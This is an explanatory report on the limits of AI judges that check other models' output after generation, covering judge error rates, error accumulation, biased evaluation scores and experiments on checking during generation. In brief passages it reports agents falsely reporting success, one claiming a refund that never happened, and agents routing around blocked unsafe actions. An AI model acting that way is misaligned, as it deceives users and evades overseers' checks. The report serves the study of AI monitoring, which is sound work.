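# The Limits of Using AI to Check AI Output After It Is Generated

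## What AI checking AI means, and why checking afterwards is said to be too late

AI checking AI means asking one language model whether the output of another is correct or acceptable. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by adding one small piece at a time to the existing text. Companies use these models to answer customers, pull figures out of documents and write software. Many also connect them to tools that let them cancel a booking, change a file or move money. A system that chooses and carries out such actions over several steps is called an agent.

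The main reason for automated checking is volume. OpenAI uses a model to review every proposed change to its internal code (Trębacz, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in an article of the same title, explain that coding systems soon write more code than people can oversee thoroughly, and that no one can simply assume the code is correct.

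As a running example, suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a pair of headphones arrived broken. The shop's assistant, built on a language model, looks up the order, checks the refund rules, tells the customer that a refund is due and calls the payment system to issue it. After the conversation ends, a second model receives the transcript and assesses whether the assistant handled the case correctly.

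The assistant here is the generator, the model that produces the output, and the second model is the judge, which checks it. Any trusted text the shop gives the judge to compare with the output, such as the refund policy or the order record, is a reference. Post-generation verification, sometimes called reactive verification, starts only when the output is complete. Online verification checks parts of the output while the generator is still writing the rest.

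### How to measure a judge

A judge can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones, so measuring its performance takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects, and the pass rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. Plain accuracy, by contrast, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check. If the assistant mishandles 75 conversations in 1,000, a judge that approves everything is right 92.5% of the time, with a pass rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

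Real judges can come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Human experts found about 7.5% of the feedback they labelled to be invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Papers differ on which class they call "positive", and a reader who misses this will read some results backwards. Jain and colleagues count a valid output as positive, so their "true negative rate" is the catch rate, and a false positive is a wrong output that the check accepts. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests checks on shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, and counts an invalid command as positive. A false positive there is a good command that the check rejects, and the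 catch rate is called "recall". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) also counts the error as positive.

Even a correctly read catch rate is an average, and it can hide a kind of error that the judge nearly always misses. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets a stricter standard for a person who questions a model about a claim. The person's review must accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model follows, and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. The review must therefore catch each false claim with probability at least 1 − δ. Benchmark averages alone can't show that a judge meets this standard.

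Coverage is the share of errors that a check could detect in principle, given what it receives and what it examines. Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone through, although the database has no record of it. A judge given only the conversation has a polite, complete and plausible answer to assess. Apart from lucky guesses, the catch rate cannot exceed coverage, even if a more capable judge reads the same transcript.

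### Errors that take effect before the verdict

An immediate error is one that something builds upon, reads or acts upon before a check of the finished output can return a verdict. Write T for the moment when the generator finishes, d for the time the judge then needs, and h for the moment when the error first has an effect. The error is immediate if

h < T + d.

This inequality does not depend on the catch rate. Even a judge that never makes a mistake delivers its verdict at T + d, after whatever happened at h. There are three forms, which differ in how much damage they do.

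Later text may build on an early error. Suppose the assistant misreads the delivery date, concludes that the thirty-day refund window is still open, works out an amount and drafts an explanation. Each step depends on the text before it, so the misread date affects all the rest. A perfect judge will reject the draft, but only after the generator has finished it, and a second attempt may repeat most of the work. If nobody has seen the draft, the loss is time and computation. The damage can be much worse when an agent edits files as it goes. Althoubi describes an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has meanwhile shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, the agent reports success, and later steps use the corrupted file.

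Most chat products stream text as the model writes it, so the text can affect a reader before the answer is complete. A customer may read "you are entitled to a full refund" several seconds before the answer ends. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check by its schedule, the list of moments at which it runs. For a response of T tokens (words or fragments of words), a check that runs once at the end has the schedule (T), while a check on every token has the schedule (1, 2, …, T). With the schedule (T), an operator must either delay the whole answer or let people read it unchecked. Amazon's cloud service offers a similar choice. In the default synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filter holds each chunk of text until it has scanned it, which adds delay. In asynchronous mode, the text goes out at once, and the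 filter can block only the chunks that follow the one it flags.

The most serious case is a wrong action that takes effect immediately. If the payment system issues a mistaken refund during a conversation, the AI judge reviews it only afterwards. Its verdict may help the accounts department, but it comes too late to prevent the refund.

Whether such an action counts as lost depends on what the shop can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. A refund that has reached the customer's account fails the last condition, as does a deleted public message, since people may remember what they read. The existence of a "refund" or "delete" command does not show that the consequences are limited.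 Waghmare and Sufi rate 203 tools in their registry as doing more than harmless reading, and they place 115 of those in the least recoverable of five classes. These are draft ratings of what tools can do, not measurements of how often agents do irreversible things in practice.

### Four claims against checking afterwards

The case against post-generation verification contains four separate claims, usually made together: that the check is late, inaccurate, partial in its coverage, and not independent of the generator. Each claim needs its own evidence.

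Many papers argue that checking after generation is too late, but they are concerned with different losses. *COVE* (Shrivastava and Dharmala, Infosys, November 2026) calls most verification approaches reactive. It objects to the expense of extra model calls and to having to regenerate malformed output once it is flagged. Neither objection concerns harm to users. The paper concedes that reactive methods work, keeps three of its own six checks after generation, and has not yet compared its system with a judge. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, Technion, November 2026) uses "timing problem" to mean that a wrong step feeds into the reasoning after it. *SentGuard* and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) are concerned with readers. The latter estimates from a partial text how harmful the likely continuation is, so that a system can step in before an explicit violation appears.

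*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), makes the case most plainly that checking actions afterwards is too late. It classes the language-model judge as a post-hoc method, useful for auditing and later learning but unable to prevent harm during execution. Althoubi also argues for checking before an action, but he relies on the other claims at least as much as on timing. He argues that a test passes if it never touches the damaged part of a file, and that a reviewing model may overlook a subtly wrong edit.

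To refute the claim that checking afterwards is too late, a product's operator would have to show that the verdict always arrives before anything depends on the output, or that whatever happens in the meantime can be fully undone with acceptable effort and expense. The claim can therefore be true of a live chat but false of a report that nobody opens until morning. For errors in reasoning, the claim can be tested by running the same check during writing and after it, with the same amount of computation, and comparing the final answers.

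The accuracy claim is that judges miss too many of the errors they could have seen. The figures from Jain and colleagues support it, but only for one task and for models that newer ones have since replaced. A high catch rate would refute the claim if the pass rate did not collapse and the errors in the test resembled those the deployed generator makes. The pass rate matters because a judge that rejects every refund has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every valid refund.

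Even a flawless judge would cover only some errors unless it could see everything that determines whether the output is right. In the refund case, it would need the order record, the policy and the payment log as well as the conversation. One practical way to test coverage is to plant errors of every kind that matters and give a careful human expert the same material the judge sees. The check probably doesn't cover errors that the expert has no means of finding.

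The judge may also not be independent of the generator. If the two share training data, or are the same model, they may both treat the same wrong answer as correct. Trębacz says that at OpenAI, the code reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model. In one test in *FinExam-10K* (2026), a model answered 369 hard finance questions by writing a program for each, and then checked its own results. The check corrected 11 wrong answers but made 10 right answers wrong. Adding more judges may not help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the failure of its experiment with juries of models to votes that were not independent. The claim about independence would be wrong if a judge proved as likely to catch its own generator's mistakes as equally difficult mistakes by an unrelated model.

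Some of these claims can be true when others are false. If the judge were perfect, only the timing claim would still hold, because the refund would still have gone out before the check. Checking earlier doesn't make the check more independent if the same model does it, and it may make the check less accurate, because the judge sees only part of the answer.

### The case for checking afterwards

Post-generation verification became common because it is easy to add. A judge model needs only the finished text, so a developer can attach one to almost any generator without access to the generator's internal workings, and can replace either model later.

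A judge that checks afterwards also sees the whole output, and some faults are visible only there. Yu and colleagues argue for earlier checks, but grant that full responses offer rich context and that verdicts on single tokens tend to be unstable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step looks routine, so a check on each step alone could approve them all. The leak appears only when someone follows the key from the log through the summary into the message.

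Most importantly, a check on finished work is not too late if the operator holds the output back until the verdict. In the terms above, this moves h to a point after T + d. *Cordon* applies this principle. It makes local changes in a provisional copy, keeps outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, and releases them only after validating the whole task. It stopped the violation before release in all 45 risky workflows tested, whereas checks modelled on existing defences did so in 14. *MemTX* (2026) describes a narrower version, which in the running example would block the refund call while the agent's belief that the customer is eligible is still tentative.

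Product documentation supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* assigns one kind of check to the final text and another to cancellations. The second kind pauses the run before the tool executes. The guide also tells developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. When a check runs matters more than what it is called, because even a check on the customer's opening message can come too late. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, that check runs alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used its tools by the time the check flags a problem.

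Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* for letting the action happen first, on the grounds that people often find it "much easier" to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. Their proposal depends on an undo function and, where undoing is impossible, on a limit to the damage. Nobody can unsend an email after some time has passed, so a cautious user might let the assistant read mail but not send it. They suggest that someone might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still keep the agent away from their bank account.

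Holding output back until it has been checked causes delay, which matters more in some uses than in others. A code change can wait an hour for review, but a customer in a live chat will not wait long for a sentence. An agent also often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. For example, the assistant cannot quote a refund number until the payment system has issued it. Blocking actions as they arise is not an easy solution either. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Holding output back also does not make the check itself more accurate. A judge that catches 25% of wrong refunds will still approve three out of four, however long it has to check them.

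## How many errors a fallible check lets through

How many errors get past a judge depends partly on how many outputs were wrong to begin with. Write e for the base rate, c for the catch rate and p for the pass rate. A share e of all outputs is wrong, and the judge mistakenly accepts a fraction 1 − c of those. The remaining 1 − e are correct, and the judge accepts a fraction p of them. If the operator releases whatever the judge accepts, the share of released outputs that are still wrong is

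e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)p].

Doctors use the same calculation, an application of Bayes' rule, to work out how likely a patient is to be ill despite a negative test.

Suppose 7.5% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a judge catches 25% of the wrong outputs and passes 96% of the correct ones, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found to be typical. The judge stops about 188 of the 750 wrong outputs and releases the other 562, along with 8,880 of the 9,250 correct ones. About 6.0% of the released outputs are therefore wrong, only a fifth less than the original 7.5%. Of the 558 outputs the judge rejects, 370, or about two-thirds, are correct.

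| Per 10,000 outputs, 750 of them wrong | No check | c = 25%, p = 96% | c = 90%, p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs released | 750 | 562 | 75 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 370 | 925 |
| Share of released outputs that are wrong | 7.5% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of flags that are right | – | 34% | 42% |
| Share of correct verdicts | 92.5% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Share of outputs accepted | 100% | 94.4% | 84.0% |

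The judge's verdict is correct for 90.7% of outputs, whereas accepting every output would be correct for 92.5%. Compared with accepting everything, each correct flag adds one correct decision and each false flag removes one, so a judge improves accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. This judge rejects 370 good outputs to stop 188 bad ones, so it can still be worth using if releasing an error does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good output.

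A judge with c = p = 90% does far better than the weak judge. It lets through one-seventh as many errors (75, or 0.9% of what the operator releases), and 42% of its flags are right. But its plain accuracy is 90.0%, slightly below the weak judge's, so anyone choosing between them on accuracy would pick the weak judge.

The check multiplies the odds that an output is wrong, initially e/(1 − e), by (1 − c)/p. That factor is 0.78 for the weak judge and 0.11 for the strong one. The check lowers the odds only if c + p exceeds 1, which is the same as a balanced accuracy above 50%. If a judge accepts most correct outputs, p is close to 1, so the factor depends almost entirely on the catch rate. A judge that accepts 96% of correct outputs would need to catch 98.8% of errors to reduce an initial error rate of 7.5% to one in a thousand among released outputs.

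Halving the generator's error rate reduces the number of errors released about as much as halving the judge's miss rate. But it also means that a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If only 1% of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the 90/90 judge would raise 1,080 flags, and 990 of them would be false. A person checking each flag would find a real error about once in twelve.

One option for rejected outputs is to ask the generator to try again. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. For the two judges above, this is 1.5 and 6.6 percentage points. In tests on 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the improvement from retrying, and did so more accurately as the number of attempts grew. Lu and colleagues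 treat it as an upper bound on that improvement. One reason to expect less in practice is that retried problems tend to be the hard ones, which have a higher base rate of errors than average.

Few people measure a working check this way, because it requires examining the accepted outputs as well as the rejected ones. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined both in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. One model answered 160 cardiology questions, and a second checked each claim in the answers against the guidelines and sent the rejected ones back for rewriting. They audited all 606 claims that the checker rejected on first pass. Of these, 284 were errors, 235 were mistakes by the checker, and the rest reflected a different source or an older version of a guideline. A physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims blind, and the estimated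 error rate among them was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

The formula assumes that rejected outputs are discarded, but Masimov and colleagues' pipeline rewrote them, and 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers came from the rewriting. The check was still worth running, because only 1.7% of the final content was genuinely wrong, which they describe as roughly a tenfold reduction.

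### Errors add up in long outputs

So far each output has counted as a single item, right or wrong. A long report contains many claims, and its reader may rely on any of them. Suppose that 2% of the claims are wrong, that a check catches 90% of those, and that someone then fixes or removes them. Each claim has a chance of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of being wrong and slipping through. If this happens to each claim independently of the others, a report of n claims keeps at least one error with probability

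1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ.

With a check that removes nine errors in ten, a 50-claim report has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a 500-claim report about 63%. Without any check, the chance for the 50-claim report would be 64%. Making the report ten times as long therefore cancels nearly all the benefit of the check. To keep the risk for the 500-claim report at 10%, the check would have to catch almost 99% of the wrong claims.

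*DeepFact* (2026), a study of reports written by AI research agents, found that a single report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and that an expert can take hours to determine whether a hard statement is true.

False alarms accumulate too. A judge that accepts 96% of correct claims would flag at least one claim in 87% of flawless 50-claim reports. An operator can't sensibly reject a whole report over one flag, so someone has to handle the claims individually.

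In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how errors accumulate across a document. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 investment memos on 30 companies, and an automated checker compared 77,272 claims in them with the companies' official filings. Depending on the system, the filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of claims, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers checked 200 of these contradictions and confirmed 188.

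If errors were independent, between 43% and 68% of memos would have been affected, depending on the system. The actual shares were lower because errors cluster. A single misreading can produce several wrong claims in the same memo. The gap was widest for OpenAI's Codex, which had the highest rate of contradicted claims but the lowest rate of affected memos. Its affected memos averaged three contradicted claims, against about one and a half for the other systems. In one memo, on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three separate sections that a sales figure was "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gave it.

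There is some evidence on the other side. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found almost no correlation between errors at different positions in the same response. But the calculation first subtracts each response's own average error rate, so it can show that one error does not lead to the next without detecting that some responses are much worse than others.

Claims that a checker cannot confirm can be concentrated in a small share of questions. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial requests, the worst tenth of questions accounted for 38% to 93% of unconfirmed claims, depending on the configuration. For one model, Kimi K3, the share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% among the shortest quarter of responses to 81% among the longest, while the rate per claim stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

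The independence formula can also be accurate or too optimistic. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) asked models to assess clinical trials and counted how often they got all ten linked decisions right. The formula predicted 89.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 89.0%. Two weaker models did worse than predicted, one scoring 8.8% against a predicted 11.9% and the other zero against 2.2%. This can happen when steps differ in difficulty, because a few hard steps spoil a chain more often than their effect on average accuracy suggests. The 10% and 63% above are best read as a guide to how risk grows with length, and a count of affected reports is better where one is possible.

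### Why raw judge scores misstate accuracy

Developers also use judges to measure how good a generator is. They run the judge over a large set of outputs and report the share it accepts as the model's accuracy. That share is the denominator of the first formula:

reported accuracy = (1 − e)p + e(1 − c).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the same expression in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the medical terms "sensitivity" for the pass rate and "specificity" for the catch rate. The reported accuracy equals the true accuracy, 1 − e, only when the judge's misses and false alarms are equal in number. In the first worked example, 562 misses outnumber 370 false alarms, so the reported accuracy is 94.4% when the true accuracy is 92.5%. The judge in the second example catches far more errors, but its 925 false alarms outnumber its 75 misses, and its reported accuracy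 of 84.0% is further from the true figure.

The direction of the bias depends on the true accuracy of the model being tested. Misses and false alarms balance when that accuracy is (1 − c) / [(1 − c) + (1 − p)], which is 94.9% for the weak judge and 50% for the strong one. A judge overestimates the model's accuracy below that point and underestimates it above.

Raw scores also shrink the differences between models. A real difference in accuracy appears in the judge's scores multiplied by c + p − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. For the weak judge J is 0.21, so a true improvement of three points shows up as about 0.6 points. Raw scores can even reverse the order of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* for yes-or-no questions on which several models get right everything the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong.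 If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the best model comes last, because it disagrees with the judge on every additional question it gets right.

If c and p are known, simple algebra removes the bias:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + c − 1) / (c + p − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers 92.5% from the weak judge's 94.4%. Using it requires estimates of c and p from outputs that people have labelled, and dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. With J at 0.21, a one-point error in the reported share moves the answer by almost five points. Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the 95% confidence interval to ten points takes about 200 labelled examples for a judge that has c = 70% and p = 90% and accepts 30% of outputs.

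Someone who has those labels could skip the judge and average the labels instead. Lee and colleagues work out when that is better. By their formula, the 90/90 judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%, so it would be better to leave the judge out for the 92.5% model in the example. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

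A second method, prediction-powered inference, avoids the division by J. People label a sample of the model's own outputs, and the evaluator uses the gap between the human and judge scores on that sample to adjust the judge's average over the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods and derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference has the lower variance. Lee and colleagues prefer the first method because it still works when the labelled sample has a different base rate from the outputs under test, provided the judge's catch rate and pass rate stay the same. This suggests that evaluators could save labelling by estimating c and p once, on one model's outputs, and reusing them for the next model.

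*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an AI judge ranked two models in the wrong order and a statistical correction made the error larger. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, tested on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. After the scores were corrected using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

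The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction took the 99% to hold for both, and so treated Gemma's many false alarms as real errors. It then divided by a J of 0.38, which made the mistake more than twice as large. Gemma's corrected accuracy came out at 24%, when the true figure was 77%. In general, if the judge's rates differ between the models by Δp and Δc, the corrected accuracy of the second model is off by

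[(1 − e)Δp − eΔc] / J,

where e is the second model's base rate and J comes from the first model. A weak judge is therefore doubly risky, since its rates need only drift a little to do great damage.

Estimating separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference with labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 15 points, three times its actual size. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference between the two, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. These figures can reveal that a correction is unreliable, but they can't confirm that it is reliable. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically tied, yet the reused correction still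 put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If every new model needs fresh labels, the judge's value as a measuring instrument comes down to how many labels it saves. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit. Suppose an evaluator has n outputs with both a human label and a judge's verdict, and as many others as she likes with only the verdict. Let b be the model's true accuracy and A the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the human label. The theorem states that if

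0.5 ≤ A ≤ b,

then no unbiased method of estimating b (one whose estimates average out to the truth) can beat 2n human labels with no judge at all. The judge saves at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

Both worked examples meet the condition, since their judges agree with the truth on 90.7% and 90.0% of outputs and the model is right on 92.5%. A judge that accepted every output would agree with the truth exactly as often as the model is right. So if A is at least one half, the theorem applies to a judge exactly when no more than half of its flags are right.

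The first of the proof's two steps uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. The unknowns are the model's accuracy and the judge's two rates. For the model's accuracy, the bound equals the variance that the best version of prediction-powered inference achieves, so no unbiased method can have a lower variance. This version saves at most a share ρ² of the labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels.

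The second step uses calculus to find the largest ρ² that the condition allows, which is one half. This is easiest to see when errors and flags are both rare, because ρ² is then close to the catch rate multiplied by the share of flags that are right. The catch rate can't exceed 1, and under the condition that share can't exceed one half. Most judges fall well short of the limit. By the exact formula, the 90/90 judge in the example saves at most about 33% of the labels, and the weak judge about 6%.

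Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving for real models on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the saving somewhat, but not above half for models as good as the judge. Those models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models judge or are judged.

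The limit of 2n labels assumes that the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2n/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the mistakes could in principle make each label as useful as twenty. A judge might be more accurate than the model where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, where someone has trained a specialised judge on plentiful data, or where a strong model grades a cheap one. Sampling each type of question separately could also help if the judge is better than the model on some types, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests this rarely saved more than half the labels.

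The theorem also assumes that the judge's rates are unknown for each new model. The limit doesn't apply to an evaluator who reuses the rates from an earlier model, and who could in principle need no new labels, but this runs the risk that Fiedler describes. The limit also applies only to measuring a model's average accuracy. The 90/90 judge saves at most a third of the labels in that task, but it stops nine in ten errors when used to filter the same outputs.

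## Experiments on checking during generation

An experiment can isolate the effect of timing only if it runs the same checker on the same problems during and after generation, with the same evidence and the same corrections allowed. Few experiments meet all these conditions. Those that come closest suggest that checking early mainly saves computation, and that it improves answers less than the headline figures imply.

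### How an early error spreads

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when it can see its past ones. Models stayed accurate for longer when they could see fewer of their earlier turns, but this remedy suits only tasks in which later steps don't depend on much earlier ones. Asking the models to verify their own work did not fully remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews this research, larger models are just as prone to self-conditioning, but the effect disappears when a model reasons at length before answering.

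The evidence is weaker for ordinary prose. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) examined answers containing at least one false sentence. Every sentence from the first error onwards was false in 26.3% of these answers on one set of questions and 48.9% on another. These figures probably overstate how often one error causes the next, because they include answers that go wrong only in the last sentence, and because a model that knows nothing about a topic may get each sentence wrong separately. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) sets a stricter test for propagation, which requires evidence that a later step depends on a confirmed error.

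A simple model shows why repeated checks could help if errors do persist. It comes from Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, a system from Microsoft Research and others that checks reasoning as a model writes it. Suppose that at each step, correct reasoning goes wrong with probability w, and wrong reasoning recovers unaided with probability r. Over a long task, the chance of being on a correct path settles at

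r / (w + r).

With w = 2% and r = 1%, that is one in three. Now add a check that notices a wrong path with probability c at each step, never raises a false alarm, and gives feedback that repairs the reasoning with probability f. The chance of recovery at each step rises from r to

cf + (1 − c)r.

With c = 50% and f = 40%, this is 20.5%, and the long-run chance of being on a correct path rises to 91%. A mediocre check does this well because it is repeated at every step, so an error missed once can still be caught later. But the calculation assumes that the checks are independent, and a checker that cannot recognise an error will miss it every time.

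Bhat and colleagues prove that checking helps for tasks of any length under certain conditions. One condition is that the checker never flags correct reasoning, or that its feedback is no more likely to derail correct reasoning than no feedback would be. When false alarms are likely, they suggest wording the feedback more mildly, for example by asking the model to consider a suggestion if appropriate.

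### How online verification works

The system that Elimelech and colleagues built at the Technion is a good example because its checker is ordinary algebra software. A model working through a derivation might write (x + 3)² = x² + 9, leaving out the term 6x.

1. **Extract a claim.** After each new chunk of text, pattern-matching code looks for completed equations. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into two claims. It skips definitions, and it also skips equations whose two sides contain different symbols, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because these usually state a condition to solve.
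2. **Check it.** The software substitutes sample values for the symbols and compares the two sides. At x = 2, the left side is 25 and the right side is 13, so the claim fails. If the software can't evaluate a claim in time, it lets the claim pass.
3. **Roll back.** The model has kept writing in the meantime. The system stops it and deletes everything after the faulty equation, but keeps the equation so that the feedback can refer to it.
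4. **Give feedback.** The system adds a short remark, worded as if the model had noticed the problem itself, that the line is wrong and that its two sides have different values. It does not supply the correct step.
5. **Resume.** The model continues from the remark. The system allows at most three rollbacks per question.

Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the model runs on separate graphics hardware. A passed check therefore doesn't interrupt the writing.

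### The Technion experiment

Elimelech and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Three open models attempted every problem five times with the checks and five times without them.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
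| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 points required 6% to 7% more tokens. Rollbacks discarded only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer on average, so deleted text made up almost none of the increase. The rest came from the models redoing their work. Qwen3-30B gave 14.9% fewer wrong answers and solved 958 problems in all five attempts, up from 796. The result for Qwen3-4B is much less certain. Its gain is not much larger than the variation between repeats, and the number of problems it solved in all five attempts rose only from 254 to 255.

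To see where the gains came from, Elimelech and colleagues also ran the checker over the finished answers from the unchecked runs, without correcting anything, so that they could compare flagged answers from both sets of runs. Accuracy on flagged answers was higher in the checked runs for all three models, while accuracy on unflagged answers did not change measurably. The overall gain is therefore roughly the share of answers flagged multiplied by the gain among them. For Qwen3-30B, 53% of answers were flagged and accuracy on them rose by 10.2 points, which gives an overall gain of 5.4 points, close to the 5.6 observed.

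The checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers from the unchecked runs, depending on the model. Of those, 21% to 51% came out right when the model attempted the problem again with checks. Some would have come out right on a second attempt anyway, because the models solve many of these problems only some of the time. The problems that models solve inconsistently also benefited most from the checks. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four unchecked attempts. Feedback on algebra seems to help a model carry out a method it already knows but does little for problems the model can't solve at all.

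The software tests each equation separately, without reference to the question. It can catch a wrong sign or a bad expansion. But if a model misreads the limits of an integral and then integrates correctly, every equation passes. A strategy that cannot solve the problem also passes, as long as the algebra is right. The checker can also wrongly reject an equation that holds only under an assumption stated in the problem.

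The experiment did not test correcting answers after generation, so it cannot show whether the timing of the feedback mattered. In principle, the same system could wait for the complete answer, return to the first faulty equation, delete everything after it and add the same feedback. The model would then resume from exactly the same text, so its final answers should be just as good on average. The later check would waste the computation spent on the deleted text, which could be most of an answer. The experiment is good evidence that outside feedback on a model's algebra helps, and that giving it early takes little computation.

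### Separating timing from other differences

Ko and colleagues compared early and late correction using the same verdicts. In their system, Streaming-VR, a small model trained to spot false statements checks an answer one sentence at a time, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, rewrites each sentence that fails. In the late-correction version, GPT-4o rewrites the whole answer if any sentence fails. The two versions' overall quality scores never differed by more than 0.2 points in the main results. Sentence-by-sentence correction used 39.8% fewer rewriting tokens on one dataset, ASQA, and 31.5% fewer on the other, QuoteSum. In a separate timing test with a smaller rewriting model, it took 3.07 seconds per question, compared with 5.98 seconds for late correction.

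However, the generator wrote every answer in full before checking began, and the researchers then split the answers into sentences to imitate a stream. Because the generator never continued from a corrected sentence, the experiment couldn't show whether early correction prevents later errors. The token saving doesn't depend on checking during generation, since a checker could also rewrite only the failing sentences in a finished answer.

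Correcting small parts of an answer can leave the text disjointed. When asked whom Sam marries in the television series *Foyle's War*, one model gave a muddled answer that also named the wrong channel. The full rewrite named the right husband and read smoothly but kept the wrong channel. Streaming-VR corrected both facts, but its text called Sam the main character's driver and then, after a "However", his former driver. Both methods also made answers less accurate when the generator was already strong. When GPT-4o wrote the ASQA answers without reference documents, rewriting with either method lowered their factual score from 34.8 to about 29.5.

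Bhat and colleagues came closer to a fair test. At intervals, their system, interwhen, runs a copy of the generator alongside the original and asks the copy to write down the current state of the reasoning. Code then checks that partial result. If it finds a fault, the system returns the original to the point where it was copied, adds feedback and lets it continue. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer. It doesn't carry out actions that change data until they have been checked.

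In the comparison version, the model finishes its answer, the same code checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-30B with up to four attempts and the tokens used relative to a single unchecked run.

| Task | Accuracy unchecked | Accuracy, checked after | Accuracy, checked during | Tokens, after | Tokens, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 106% | 69% |
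| Logic puzzles | 95.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 109% | 112% |
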